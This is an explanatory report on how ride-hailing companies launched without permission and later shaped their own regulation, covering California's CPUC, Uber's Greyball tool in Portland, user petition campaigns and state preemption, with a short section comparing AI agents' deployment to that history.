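# When private deployment outruns public oversight: what ride-hailing and similar platforms suggest about AI agents

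## What it means for a regulator to be overtaken

Ride-hailing companies use smartphone apps to match passengers with drivers who use their own cars. The business grew up in San Francisco, where Uber started in 2010 with licensed black cars. In 2012 two rivals, Lyft and SideCar, began sending ordinary car owners to pick up paying passengers without a permit, and Uber soon followed. California law calls such a firm a transportation network company, or TNC. By June 2017, 48 US states had passed laws on these companies, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *The TNC Regulatory Landscape* (2017). Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company Didi handled more than 28 billion trips in 2024, including deliveries, according to Hall's *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026).

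Home-rental and scooter companies took a similar path in many cities. They launched first, and public bodies then spent years regaining authority over the services, data about them and some leverage over the companies. AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, have revived interest in that history.

### Taxi rules before the apps

Taxis were already among the most heavily regulated small businesses in American cities. A city or county typically checked drivers' backgrounds, inspected the cars, required liability insurance and set the fare, which combined a starting charge with an amount per mile or, in slow traffic, per minute. Many places also required taxis to serve every neighbourhood, expecting busy districts and hours to pay for quiet ones. The most disputed rule limited the number of cabs. In New York, Chicago and Boston, each cab needed a permit that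 its holder could sell, called a medallion after the metal plate on the car. These details come from *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016), a study by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body. In a survey of 103 US cities from the early 1980s, 87 percent restricted entry to the trade in some way and 77 percent regulated fares.

That survey comes from *An Economic Analysis of Taxicab Regulation*, a 1984 staff report by Frankena and Pautler, two economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. They and the National Academies explain the origin of the limits differently. In the National Academies' account, unemployed workers began driving taxis in large numbers during the Great Depression, many without insurance, and fought each other for fares at the kerb, so cities stopped issuing licences. Frankena and Pautler date the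 movement to the late 1920s, after a series of fare wars, and emphasise lobbying by public transit firms, the established taxi fleets and their national association. They note that nearly all the significant barriers to entry in Los Angeles were in place before the price competition of the Depression began.

The limits on cab numbers outlasted their original motive, whatever it was. Boston capped its cabs at 1,575 in 1930 and had the same cap in 1980. New York fixed its number in 1937 and added almost none for some sixty years. Existing owners generally opposed new licences because each one would cut into their income. Medallion prices show what the scarcity was worth, since the right to drive a cab would cost nothing in an open market. In the OECD's *Taxi Services Regulation and Competition* (2007), the US delegation reported that New York medallions had recently sold at auction for more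 than $590,000 each.

Frankena and Pautler found no persuasive economic case for capping the number of cabs or setting minimum fares. Both raised prices and waiting times, and they hurt poor people most, because poor people spend a larger share of their income on taxis. Another study, done for the US Department of Transportation and cited by Federal Trade Commission staff in 1987, estimated the cost to consumers at nearly $800 million a year. But a passenger hailing a cab cannot judge its brakes or insurance, and Frankena and Pautler thought safety standards, insurance requirements and fare ceilings were defensible.

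Cities that opened the taxi trade to new entrants had mixed results. Of 18 that did so between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, 14 later brought back some limits. New drivers crowded the stands at airports and big hotels, which already had enough cabs, and in Atlanta service to minority neighbourhoods fell even as the number of cabs doubled. Frankena and Pautler viewed the results more favourably. They blamed the failures on high fares at airport stands and found that open entry had worked well for cabs ordered by telephone, about three-quarters of trips. The National Academies found that few new firms entered the telephone trade, because a newcomer needed a large fleet and heavy advertising before it could serve callers quickly.

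### What the app changed

Ride-hailing apps removed much of that obstacle. *Ridesourcing services*, Deighton-Smith's case study for the OECD, describes two innovations that work together. Software uses the phone's location to match a passenger with a nearby driver, and it takes payment without cash. The drivers work part-time in cars they already own, so more cars can be on the road when demand rises, such as on a Friday night, without anyone paying for a fleet that sits idle at other times.

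Passengers gained a great deal. Hall cites an estimate, based on how riders responded to changing prices, that for every dollar they spent, customers of UberX, Uber's private-car service, got $1.60 of benefit beyond what they paid, or about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. The effects on everyone else are less certain. Studies of public transport use after ride-hailing arrived found changes ranging from a 38.9 percent fall to a 146 percent rise, with an average close to zero. Some of that spread comes from differences in method, but some is probably real variation between cities, in which case a city cannot use national averages to determine how ride-hailing is affecting it.

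The app also blurred the legal distinction between taxis and limousines. Traditionally, a taxi could pick up people who hailed it on the street, while a limousine had to be booked ahead, with a document to prove it. PublicCEO, a news site for local government, pointed out that summoning a car by phone is often quicker than hailing one. But the app immediately produces an electronic trip contract, so the ride counts as booked. In California, cities and counties regulated taxis, while the state regulated booked cars. A service that took its customers largely from taxis could therefore fall outside the authority of the officials who regulated taxis.

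### The public bodies and what they need

The state regulator is the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also oversees electricity, gas and telephone companies. San Francisco has two transport agencies of its own. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) runs the buses and licenses taxis, and the County Transportation Authority plans the network and manages congestion. Neither regulates ride-hailing, according to the SFMTA's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Access for All Reporting* page. Preemption is the legal term for a higher level of government removing a lower level's power to make its own rules on a subject. New York City kept regulation local. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) licenses yellow cabs and car services, and Uber had to register among the latter. In London, a single body, Transport for London, licenses black cabs, minicabs and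 the firms that take minicab bookings.

To oversee an activity, any of these bodies needs four things, which together make up its public capacity:

- authority, meaning legal power over the activity;
- information about what is going on, in a form it can use;
- staff with the skill and time to act on that information;
- sanction, meaning the power to stop or punish a company.

In 2012 the CPUC had the first of these but not enough of the rest. It regarded its authority over paid passenger transport as clear, and in August it sent SideCar and Lyft letters ordering them to stop. In October its general counsel told Claims Journal (2012), an insurance trade publication, that both were still operating. On 14 November the CPUC (2012) announced citations of $20,000 each against Lyft, SideCar and Uber, but the companies kept operating. In 2013 it signed settlements that let them continue while it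 wrote rules. It received no regular reports from the companies in those years because the requirement to report was introduced with those rules.

The California State Auditor's June 2014 audit, *California Public Utilities Commission*, examined how the commission's staff policed passenger carriers such as limousines, airport shuttles and charter buses, so its figures bear on ride-hailing only indirectly. On average, the commission took 46 days to open an investigation after a complaint and 238 days to complete one. Investigators confirmed violations in 25 of the 40 cases reviewed, and the commission issued citations in 13. Fourteen people had held seven key management posts over four years. The commission had enough money, having collected about $2.2 million more from carriers in the previous year than it spent on regulating them. Capitol Weekly's *Auditor targets PUC's transportation section*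 reported that the enforcement branch's manual dated from 1992 and did not seem ready for ride-hailing.

### Measuring the delay

A regulator is overtaken when a service reaches mass use before three intervals have ended: from launch to the first binding rule, from that rule to usable data, and from a violation to a sanction. The claim that a company has overtaken a regulator is vague until someone measures these intervals.

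Private-car ride-hailing in California went from launch to rule in between one and two years. Lyft and SideCar were operating by August 2012, and the CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) followed in September 2013. Counted from Uber's start with black cars, the interval was about three years. The decision required each company to hold a permit, check drivers' criminal records, train drivers and carry insurance, but it set no limit on the number of cars. The interval measures only speed, so a weak rule counts the same as a strict one. San Francisco's taxi companies, for example, had to meet emission standards and had duties to carry disabled passengers under a city programme. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Memo to Supervisor Mar*, by a legislative analyst, found no equivalent for ride-hailing companies in the state's rules.

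How long it took to get data after the rule depends on who needed it. The companies have had to file annual reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) since 2014, roughly a year after the rule. San Francisco's planners waited much longer. After a long dispute over confidentiality, the CPUC treated the reports as public by default only from the 2020 edition, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority requested that edition in February 2022, more than eight years after the rule. In the meantime, the city had to rely on an estimate from late 2016 that university researchers helped it build. The Authority's *TNCs Today* (2017) estimated that ride-hailing cars were making more than 170,000 trips within the city on a typical weekday, about twelve times as many as taxis and 15 percent of all vehicle trips there. At that point, there was no public data on whether the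 companies were inspecting cars and insuring drivers as the rule required.

**Violation to sanction.** The 2012 citations came quickly, about three months after the letters. The 2014 audit implies that ordinary complaints against other carriers took a year or more, because the commission first had to investigate and then took over five months to penalise a carrier after confirming a violation. The 2012 case also shows that conduct may continue after the penalty, where this measure ends, so whether the company changed what it was doing is worth recording separately.

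### The pacing problem

A common explanation for such delays is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law can, so oversight inherently lags. Ride-hailing partly supports this claim. The CPUC opened its rulemaking in December 2012 and took nine months to complete several rounds of written comments, a conference and a two-day workshop. Lyft expanded from 15 markets to 65 in 2014. Deighton-Smith (2021), in *Regulating app-based mobility services*, adds that officials can rarely see how disruptive a new service will be when it enters the market.

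The speed of invention fits the California dates poorly as a full explanation. The US delegation to the OECD had already named computer-based dispatch in 2007 as perhaps the biggest change ahead for the industry. The longest delay, over data, had little to do with the speed of invention, because the companies' computers record every ride-hailing trip from the first day and the city lacked only access to those records. Deighton-Smith also lists causes that would slow a government down at any pace of technical change, including established firms' lobbying to keep things as they are and officials' own aversion to risk.

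The new companies' strategies can also cause some of the delay. A firm may arrange its business so that it faces lighter rules than its rivals (regulatory arbitrage), or enter a market with a plan that includes changing the law (regulatory entrepreneurship).

### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as using software, buying things or writing code, with limited human involvement. A chatbot asked to help plan a trip might return a list of flights. An agent given the same request can search the airline sites, pick a flight, fill in the passenger's details and pay, and the person may see only the confirmation.

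People compare agents with ride-hailing because the two look similar in several ways. Private companies decide when to release agents and can reach very large numbers of users within weeks. Agents do work that existing law already covers when a person does it, such as making purchases or handling someone's records, and it is often unclear how that law applies when software does the work. The companies that run agents also hold most of the records of what the agents did. Timing is another reason for the comparison. Hall, writing about driverless taxis, expects the rules made for human-driven ride-hailing to shape how governments treat what comes next, because interests that form around early rules make later reform harder.

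## How ride-hailing companies started before they had permission

Uber began by offering licensed limousine drivers extra work between bookings through its app, then called UberCab. Even so, by late October 2010 both the SFMTA and the CPUC had ordered the company to stop, according to *Let UberCab be Uber*, an online petition by a supporter, mikerowan. Uber kept operating. The law professor Michael Kang points out in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) that obeying the city's order would have closed the service before many people had tried it.

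Private cars carried more legal risk. When Lyft and SideCar began sending ordinary car owners to collect passengers, Uber at first lobbied local governments to prosecute them. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Uber then launched its own private-car service, UberX, and joined Lyft in arguing that the existing rules did not cover such rides. Kalanick had a commercial motive for calling Lyft's trips criminal, but his statement makes it hard to believe that Uber was unaware of the legal problem when it launched UberX.

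Ride-hailing companies later used much the same method in many cities. A company chose an activity whose legality was debatable and described itself as a technology firm rather than a carrier. It launched, kept operating when officials ordered it to stop, and negotiated once it had customers. These steps are easy to follow in California because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) published the companies' arguments along with its own.

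### Finding a grey area

California law defined a charter-party carrier, its term for a booked car service, as anyone who carries people by motor vehicle for compensation on a public highway. On its face, that covered Lyft and SideCar. But the law contained eleven exemptions, and SideCar told the CPUC that its service fell within them. One covered non-commercial transport, which the commission had interpreted to mean non-profit organisations. Another covered ridesharing, such as a car pool to work, where the lift is incidental to the driver's own journey. The SFMTA replied that no exemption applied because these drivers took paying passengers wherever they wanted to go. The California Highway Patrol added that even a donation counted as payment if the intent was to run a for-hire service.

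Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, argue that a motivated company can often create a legal grey area. Even if a statute plainly covers the business, the company can say that the officials who wrote it could not have had in mind a service that did not yet exist. Barry and Pollman think that whether this reading is correct is secondary for the company. The argument gives it a respectable reason to keep operating, which it will usually try to do until regulators act.

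Uber's main argument to the CPUC, made in January 2013, was that it was not a charter-party carrier. It added that the legislature had recently exempted internet-based services from the commission's regulation, and that regulating Uber would conflict with state and federal policy on online information services. SideCar likewise called itself a technology platform. A carrier needs a permit, insurance and checks on its drivers, but the CPUC might have had no power over a firm that only supplied software. Luxor Cab, a taxi company, replied that a new way of summoning a car did not change the nature of the business.

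### Operating through orders and fines

By the time Uber made that argument, the CPUC had fined it, Lyft and SideCar. In November 2012, the CPUC cited the companies for failing to show evidence of liability insurance and workers' compensation cover, to test drivers for drugs, and to enrol them in a state scheme that notifies employers about drivers' records. The companies had 20 days to pay or appeal.

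Elsewhere the companies treated fines as a running cost. According to Kang, Uber had more than 10,000 drivers in Miami-Dade County, Florida, and paid the fines and impound fees the county charged them. The philosopher Robert Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, puts the total that Uber and Lyft paid there at about $4 million, which would be roughly $400 per Uber driver even if Uber had paid all of it.

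Paying drivers' fines also weakens street-level enforcement. Inspectors deal with drivers, who may have little money and can be scared off by a single fine. Once the company promises to pay, fines no longer deter drivers, and the city has to find a way to pressure the company itself. Uber made this promise in Paris, where it kept UberPop running after a new transport law made it illegal. Barry and Pollman quote Uber's French general manager as saying that the company wanted drivers to feel as confident as it did about its interpretation of the law.

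Court orders did not always stop the companies. In Philadelphia, UberX and Lyft operated in violation of an injunction, and the city's rules eventually changed to allow them. In the Netherlands, however, regulators refused to legalise UberPop, which used drivers without taxi licences, and Uber later closed it there.

### How California made the services legal

On 20 December 2012, five weeks after announcing the fines, the CPUC opened a proceeding to write rules for the new services. It said it did not want to "stifle innovation" and invited comments on safety, insurance, access and its own jurisdiction. Because settlements let the companies operate in the meantime, prohibiting private-car services would now have meant closing businesses that were running with the commission's consent.

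Uber and the taxi industry both argued against state regulation, but for different reasons. Uber said it was not a carrier. The Taxicab Paratransit Association of California said the rides could not qualify as prearranged because the cars came on demand. Accepting the association's argument would have made the services look like taxis, which cities and counties regulate. The commission rejected both arguments, holding that the companies carried passengers for compensation, that the rides counted as prearranged, and that neither federal telecommunications law nor the state's utilities code exempted the companies.

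Uber had lost its argument about jurisdiction, but it could keep operating. On 19 September 2013 the commission created a new legal category, the transportation network company. It covers any organisation in California that provides prearranged rides for compensation, using an app or other online platform to connect passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles. The CPUC (2013) announced 28 rules for these companies, including requirements for a permit, driver checks and training, a 19-point car inspection, a zero-tolerance policy on drugs and alcohol, and insurance of at least $1 million per incident, which was stricter than the standard for limousines. The insurance minimum applied while a driver was on the way to a passenger or carrying one, but not while the driver was waiting for a request with the app open.

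The commission gave permits to the companies and left them to check their own drivers and cars. A month before the vote, SFMTA's *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* (2013) had urged the commission not to delegate the enforcement of critical safety rules to the businesses it was regulating. The decision also required companies to report data, which later led to long disputes over who could see it.

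Uber welcomed the proposal in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (July 2013), saying that its original business with licensed drivers could continue unchanged and that UberX had applied safety and insurance safeguards from the start. Six months earlier, Uber had denied that the commission had any authority over it. The commissioners were also pleased, and their president, Michael Peevey, said the rules would let the new companies compete with older forms of transport and give drivers and consumers more choice.

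### Arbitrage and entrepreneurship

The early limousine service and UberX illustrate two strategies that people often confuse. In regulatory arbitrage, a business accepts the existing rules but changes the form of what it does, not the substance, so that lighter rules apply. UberCab had elements of this, since its limousines provided much of the same service as taxis under the rules for booked cars. UberX illustrates what Barry and Pollman named regulatory entrepreneurship, in which a company starts a business whose success depends significantly on new law and plans from the outset to bring that change about.

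One way to tell regulatory arbitrage from regulatory entrepreneurship is to imagine that the law stays the same and officials fully enforce it. A business built on arbitrage does well, because its profit comes from a gap in the rules. A regulatory entrepreneur has to close, shrink or give up the part of its plan that depended on a new law. UberX depended on a new law wherever the existing one required a taxi licence for every driver who carried paying passengers. A regulatory entrepreneur can still use arguments from arbitrage. Uber called itself a technology company to try to escape the existing rules, and this helped it stay open until it obtained new ones.

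Regulatory entrepreneurship differs from ordinary lobbying in that changing the law is part of the business plan from the start. American carmakers lobbied for decades against fuel-efficiency standards, but they did not found their companies on plans to change the law. Tesla is closer to Uber because it planned from the beginning to sell cars directly to customers, although many states required manufacturers to sell through independent dealers.

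Barry and Pollman apply the concept to a line of business rather than a whole company. Google's search engine was plainly legal, for example, but its self-driving car project depended on states opening their roads to such cars. They also count informal changes in the law, because a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule gives the company what it needs without changing the rule's text. They concede that the boundary is a matter of degree, because nearly every company would like some law to be different.

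### When the strategy works

Barry and Pollman identify scalability, connectedness and mass appeal as the business features that help most, because a company may need its users to defend it politically.

- **Scalability** means that the business can add users quickly and cheaply. A software company can do this. An advertising agency cannot, because it tailors its work to each client.
- **Connectedness** means that the company deals with its users often, can easily send them messages and knows something about them. If it knows where they live, it can direct them to their own representatives.
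- **Mass appeal** means having supporters at different income levels. Studies of American policymaking find that the law is most likely to change when high earners want it to, while people who depend on the service for income make more sympathetic advocates.

Whether a company starts without permission depends as much on the law as on the business. A company can absorb a civil fine, but its executives are less willing to risk prison. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and Barry and Pollman say that this has made mobile payment companies less willing to test legal limits. Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, advised startups that if the violation is fairly minor, their officers risk little more than the failure of the company.

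State and local laws are also easier to influence than national ones. They usually change faster, influencing them costs less, and a company can choose where to begin and withstand losing in some places. It can also use one place to put pressure on another. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber in 2014, the company opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in several Portland suburbs. The city's mayor said that Uber had surrounded Portland and then pressed it to follow.

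Elected officials respond more to a large group of users than judges do. Napster, the music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, were both popular, but they lost in federal court under national copyright law and went bankrupt. The makers of video recorders, however, won their copyright case in the Supreme Court, and Federal Express helped persuade Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, after its largest competitor had switched sides. Kang adds that popularity gives little protection against private lawsuits, because a competitor who sues doesn't need voters' support.

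Ride-hailing in California met most of these conditions. The penalty was a modest fine, the rules were state and local, and the companies grew their services without having to buy cars. But Barry and Pollman drew their list mainly from prominent companies, so it is more useful for explaining well-known successes and failures than for predicting how often a new entrant will succeed.

### Which rules the companies avoided

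Whether the strategy benefits the public depends partly on which rules it defeats. In *Efficiencies and Regulatory Shortcuts* (2016), Benjamin Edelman and Damien Geradin distinguish rules that mainly protected existing firms, such as limits on the number of taxis, from rules that protected passengers and bystanders, such as insurance requirements, vehicle inspections and driver checks. They are sceptical of the first kind but think platforms should follow the second. Frankena and Pautler had made a similar distinction for taxis three decades earlier. The case for requiring insurance is especially strong because a pedestrian hit by an underinsured car did not choose to take the ride.

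Some of Miami-Dade's rules were clearly protectionist. According to Kang, a passenger who wanted a hired car other than a taxi had to book it at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare of more than three times the hourly taxi rate. It is hard to see how either rule made passengers safer.

The violations listed in California's 2012 citations, by contrast, concerned insurance, drug testing and driver records, which are the kinds of rule that Edelman and Geradin would keep. None concerned a limit on the number of cars or a minimum fare. The companies were cited for not filing evidence of insurance, which does not prove that they had none. But they were carrying passengers while the commission could not confirm that those passengers were covered.

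Kang reports that Uber and Lyft generally accepted city rules on passenger safety but fought limits on entry and competition. Important exceptions included mandatory fingerprinting of drivers. Both companies left Austin, Texas, in 2016 after voters sided with the city in a dispute over that requirement.

### Greyball in Portland

In Portland, Uber concealed its operations from the people enforcing the law. It began service there in December 2014 without permits, and the city ordered it to stop and sued. On 5 December a city official used the app near a concert hall to book four rides within half an hour, and each time the driver cancelled.

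In March 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a software tool called Greyball to keep regulators from getting rides. Without rides, inspectors could not check drivers' licences or insurance, or gather evidence that the service was operating illegally. Uber's general counsel had approved the tool, and the company had used it in several countries.

After Portland opened an inquiry, Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts in the city between 5 and 19 December 2014, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). The bureau identified 16 of them as belonging to government officials. The tool blocked 29 ride requests from enforcement officers, all made through three of the tagged accounts. Uber agreed to suspend service on 21 December because of the city's lawsuit, and returned with a permit in April 2015, when Portland began a 120-day trial of ride-hailing.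 It removed the tags on the day the trial began.

The bureau also looked for signs of later evasion. Its officers inspected some cars by ordering them through the app and others by walking up to drivers waiting at the airport. If a company had been recognising officers and sending them its best drivers, the cars ordered through the app should have done better. The bureau found no marked difference, and passenger complaints showed no suspicious pattern either. It acknowledged that this could not rule out the use of such software after April 2015. Lyft denied ever using anything similar, and the bureau found no evidence that it had.

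Portland then asked 60 other agencies about their experience, and 17 replied. Seven suspected that a company had used Greyball or similar software against them, and four said they had evidence, though one had only anecdotes. We can infer little from these numbers about how common the practice was, because most agencies did not answer and only eight of the 17 carried out street inspections, the obvious way to notice that officers cannot get a ride.

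The city imposed no fine or other penalty, according to *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017), a Reuters report in Fortune that September. Portland first explicitly banned blocking officials in its trial rules of April 2015, after the conduct Uber had admitted. The bureau recommended stronger wording, with fines or the loss of a permit for future evasion, and more enforcement staff. Uber said it was pleased the investigation had closed. Federal prosecutors in northern California had told the city that they were also investigating Uber, in what Reuters described as a criminal investigation into Greyball. It is unclear how that investigation ended.

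### Was it wrong to launch illegally?

Hughes argues that in a democracy this way of doing business is presumptively wrong, even when the company has good reasons to dislike the rules. He reasons that every business expects others to leave its money, premises and equipment alone, and that most of these property rights exist only because the law defines them. He says business regulation belongs to the same system because it sets the terms on which competitors may use what they own. For example, a bar that sells alcohol to under-age customers takes trade from bars that obey the law. It relies on the law to protect its own property while denying its competitors the fair terms the law gives them.

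Hughes holds that a business must obey a rule it dislikes when three conditions are met: the rule has a reasonable, good-faith defence; a democratic process exists for changing it, even a flawed one; and the business itself relies on substantial property rights. He thinks breaking a segregation law was admirable, because nobody could reasonably defend such a law. But he concludes that UberX was wrong to operate illegally in Philadelphia, even though he has serious concerns about both the fairness of the city's taxi rules and how the city made them.

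Kang thinks that this kind of lawbreaking can make lawmaking more democratic. Taxi rules had protected existing firms for decades with little attention from voters. If the companies had waited for permission, regulators might have stopped them before the public knew what the service was like. By launching without it, the companies let people try the service and gave legislators evidence of what voters wanted. Kang describes the companies as well-funded businesses pursuing profit and does not compare them with civil rights protesters. He accepts that the public may decide against them, as Austin's voters did.

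The two accounts disagree about how good the ordinary political process has to be before a company must use it. Hughes argues that a company must use even a flawed process. Kang doubts that the process would have given ride-hailing a hearing, and the history of taxi regulation partly supports him, since limits on taxi numbers survived for decades after economists had pointed out how they harmed passengers.

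Kang's defence is weaker where the public cannot see what it is supposed to judge. Passengers notice the price and waiting time on every trip, but they learn whether the insurance is adequate only after a crash. Greyball, which Kang mentions only in passing, made this problem worse by hiding the service from the officials whose job was to check such things. If launching illegally is valuable because it gives lawmakers information, a company that also blocks inspectors weakens its best justification for doing so.

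Portland's later trial suggests that a city can get much of the same information from a service that has permission to operate. Uber stopped operating, a task force reviewed the rules, and ride-hailing returned four months later under temporary conditions that included inspections and monthly trip data. Kang could fairly reply that Portland might have held the trial later, or not at all, if Uber had not launched first.

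## How popularity with users was turned into favourable law

Banning a ride-hailing service before anyone has tried it upsets few people, but once the company has operated in a city for a year or two, a ban would take a convenient ride from thousands of passengers and income from thousands of drivers. Barry and Pollman call such a company "too big to ban", meaning that so many people use it that stopping it would hurt officials politically.

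Having many users does not in itself put much pressure on a city council, because passengers mostly do not know each other and few of them follow transport policy. But Uber could reach all its passengers at once, because they had to give an email address to use its app. *Disrupting Democracy* (Claypool, 2016), a critical report for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes how Uber used this in conflicts with eight US cities. When officials tried to enforce existing rules or write new ones, Uber asked its customers to sign a petition to "save Uber", even when the proposal would only have applied standards similar to those for taxis. These petitions could collect tens of thousands of signatures, which strengthened the company's lobbying.

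Uber often made its disputes as public as it could, whereas companies have usually sought political influence through private access to officials. "We are running a political campaign and the candidate is Uber," Travis Kalanick said, adding that a product had to win by 98 to 2, not 51 to 49. The company hired David Plouffe, a former campaign strategist for Barack Obama, to lead the effort.

Uber could also threaten to leave. Taxi owners had invested in medallions and cars, so they had to accept whatever a city decided. Uber owned no cars, and Claypool argues that it would lose little by quitting one city except future growth there. If it left, its passengers would notice immediately, and many would blame the council.

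### The New York cap

In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap that would have limited Uber's growth in the country's largest taxi market. Uber offered free rides to passengers willing to protest at City Hall, and free T-shirts and sandwiches to passers-by who joined in. It also contacted passengers and drivers through its app, and they sent the city more than 20,000 emails in five days.

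In July the company added a "de Blasio" button to the app, which supposedly showed what the service would be like under the mayor's proposal. It consistently displayed a 25-minute wait. The app then directed users to a petition against the proposal. The city dropped it on 22 July, about a week after the button appeared.

The timing suggests that the email campaign mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the television advertisements Uber was running against the mayor. Sending an email took only a few taps on a phone, so officials could not easily tell how strongly the senders felt or how many would change their vote over the issue.

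The button also shows the problem with letting a company tell its users what a policy will do. Real waiting times vary with the hour and the neighbourhood, so a constant prediction of 25 minutes worked mainly as advertising, and users could not check it. In *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process*, Edelman accuses Uber of giving users incomplete information to provoke an immediate reaction, both in New York and in a later dispute with the CPUC over accounts for teenagers. He adds that in 2015 Uber delivered eight boxes to regulators in St Louis that supposedly held petitions but contained only bottles of water.

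Uber's victory in New York was temporary, since the city adopted a cap in 2018. But for three years it kept growing without one.

### One set of rules for taxis and another for Uber

Stopping a hostile proposal does not make a service legal. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes how Uber went from defying the old rules to operating under new ones, a pattern it calls "disruptive regulation". First, the newcomer gets away with ignoring the existing rules, which remain in force. Officials then write separate rules for the newcomer, while its established competitors remain under the old ones.

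California followed this pattern closely. The California Public Utilities Commission's new category for ride-hailing companies had no cap on cars, while taxis stayed under local rules that ordinary deregulation would have lifted.

Collier and her colleagues call the politics behind this "challenger capture". In the usual account of regulatory capture, an established industry gains influence over its regulator and uses that influence to keep competitors out, as taxi owners had done with limits on licences. In challenger capture, the newcomer largely gets the rules it wants. The contest is mainly between two organised business interests, and passengers and drivers depend on one or the other to speak for them, which the researchers call surrogate representation. Uber chose the disputes in which it mobilised large numbers of passengers and drivers.

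This arrangement served passengers better than drivers. Passengers, drivers and Uber all wanted the service to stay open, but drivers disagreed with the company over pay and over whether they were employees. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017), a working paper by the same researchers that draws partly on surveys and interviews with drivers, reports that 34 states had passed ride-hailing laws by August 2016, and that rules about labour were conspicuously absent from the regulation of these companies. Taxi companies did not ask for such rules either. They had little to gain from raising the subject, because most taxi drivers had been independent contractors since the 1970s. Lawyers for the drivers took the question of employment status to court instead, but had achieved little by 2018.

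The researchers support their account by following Uber through city governments, state legislatures and the courts. This shows how outcomes differed between issues and institutions, but all the evidence concerns one unusually successful company. "Capture" may also be too strong a word for some of the results. For example, California required ride-hailing companies to carry more insurance than limousines, which a regulator that simply did what the companies wanted would be unlikely to do.

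### What user campaigns achieved

Wen, Walker and Yue (2024), in *By the People and for the People*, tested how well such campaigns worked across US states between 2012 and 2019. They recorded the years in which ride-hailing companies asked users to petition a state government, and the year in which each state first passed a law allowing the services. They also scored how strict each state's rules were, giving one point for each of four requirements that the companies opposed:

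- more insurance than the companies and insurers had agreed on in a compromise of March 2015;
- fingerprint checks on drivers;
- a commercial licence for drivers;
- an annual vehicle inspection by a third party.

Legalisation was more than four times as likely where there was a user campaign, but the rules were also about 75 percent stricter on this scale. Where the companies' share of a state's registered lobbyists was one standard deviation higher, legalisation was almost 50 percent more likely and the rules were 20 percent less strict.

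Wen and colleagues suggest that users helped a company when they wanted what it wanted, and could hurt it when they did not. Passengers wanted the service to be legal, but many also wanted safe drivers and adequate insurance. Legislators could see from a campaign that voters were paying attention to ride-hailing, and some may have responded by protecting those voters as well as legalising the service.

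Further tests gave some support to this explanation. The campaigns were associated with stricter rules only where users could write their own messages to lawmakers, not where they had to send the company's text unchanged. Both effects were stronger where legislators faced closer political competition. The association with stricter rules also held for rules passed after legalisation, which counts against the possibility that companies had simply accepted them in exchange for becoming legal.

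These results do not prove that the campaigns caused either outcome, because companies may choose to campaign in states where they expect to win or where the opposition is already strong. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using Airbnb hosts' protests to predict where ride-hailing companies would campaign. That correction works only if the protests had no other connection with ride-hailing laws. The researchers accept that there might be one and make no causal claim. The strictness score has a maximum of four, so a 75 percent increase may mean only one or two extra requirements.

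User campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of Uber's lobbyists kept growing. Wen and colleagues think Uber may have learned that campaigns had a drawback. It may also just have needed fewer of them, because many states had already legalised the services.

### From city councils to state legislatures

Austin shows how a company could lose a public campaign in a city and still get the law it wanted. Uber and Lyft launched there in summer 2014, although officials said the rules did not permit it. The council soon gave them temporary permission by six votes to one. In December 2015 the council voted nine to two for new rules that included fingerprinting drivers, which taxi companies already did.

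Uber had fought the proposal with television advertisements and an attack on its main author, council member Ann Kitchen. It said the rules belonged to the age of the horse and buggy, and added a "Kitchen's Uber" option to its app that let customers book a horse and buggy. After the vote, a political committee funded largely by Uber and Lyft paid people to collect more than 25,000 signatures, enough to force a referendum. According to Claypool, the two companies gave the committee $8.6 million. The previous record for an Austin campaign was $1.2 million, for a mayoral race.

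Austin's voters sided with the city on its fingerprint rule for drivers, and Uber and Lyft left. The result fits Wen and colleagues' finding that users who liked the service did not necessarily oppose checks on its drivers. The companies then turned to the state. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute described a bill before the state legislature that would replace the ordinances of 20 Texas cities with a single law. The bill passed in 2017, and both companies returned to Austin without having to accept the fingerprint rule.

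State preemption spared the companies from having to fight local bans one at a time. Cities adopted 130 bans on ride-hailing between 2009 and 2019, according to Wen and colleagues, and a company could defeat many of them and still face others. One state law could override local bans throughout the state. Many state legislators also represented places with few taxis and little traffic, so they had less reason than city councils to worry about either.

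The companies had enough lobbyists to pursue this strategy in most of the country. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states, and Uber and Lyft together had more than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. These figures come from *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group that opposed the companies. The Regulatory Review's *Uber and Lyft Lobby Their Way to Deregulation and Preemption* (2018) summarises that report's account of Oregon, Ohio and Washington, where Uber brought the legislation it wanted and the legislature passed it.

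Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing law in 2014, according to Mobility Lab, a transport research group. California had acted a year earlier through a decision by its regulator rather than a statute. By 2018 Vermont had become the 49th state with statewide rules, according to Theall's *Dear Ms. Councilwoman, "What Can You Do About Uber in the City?"*.

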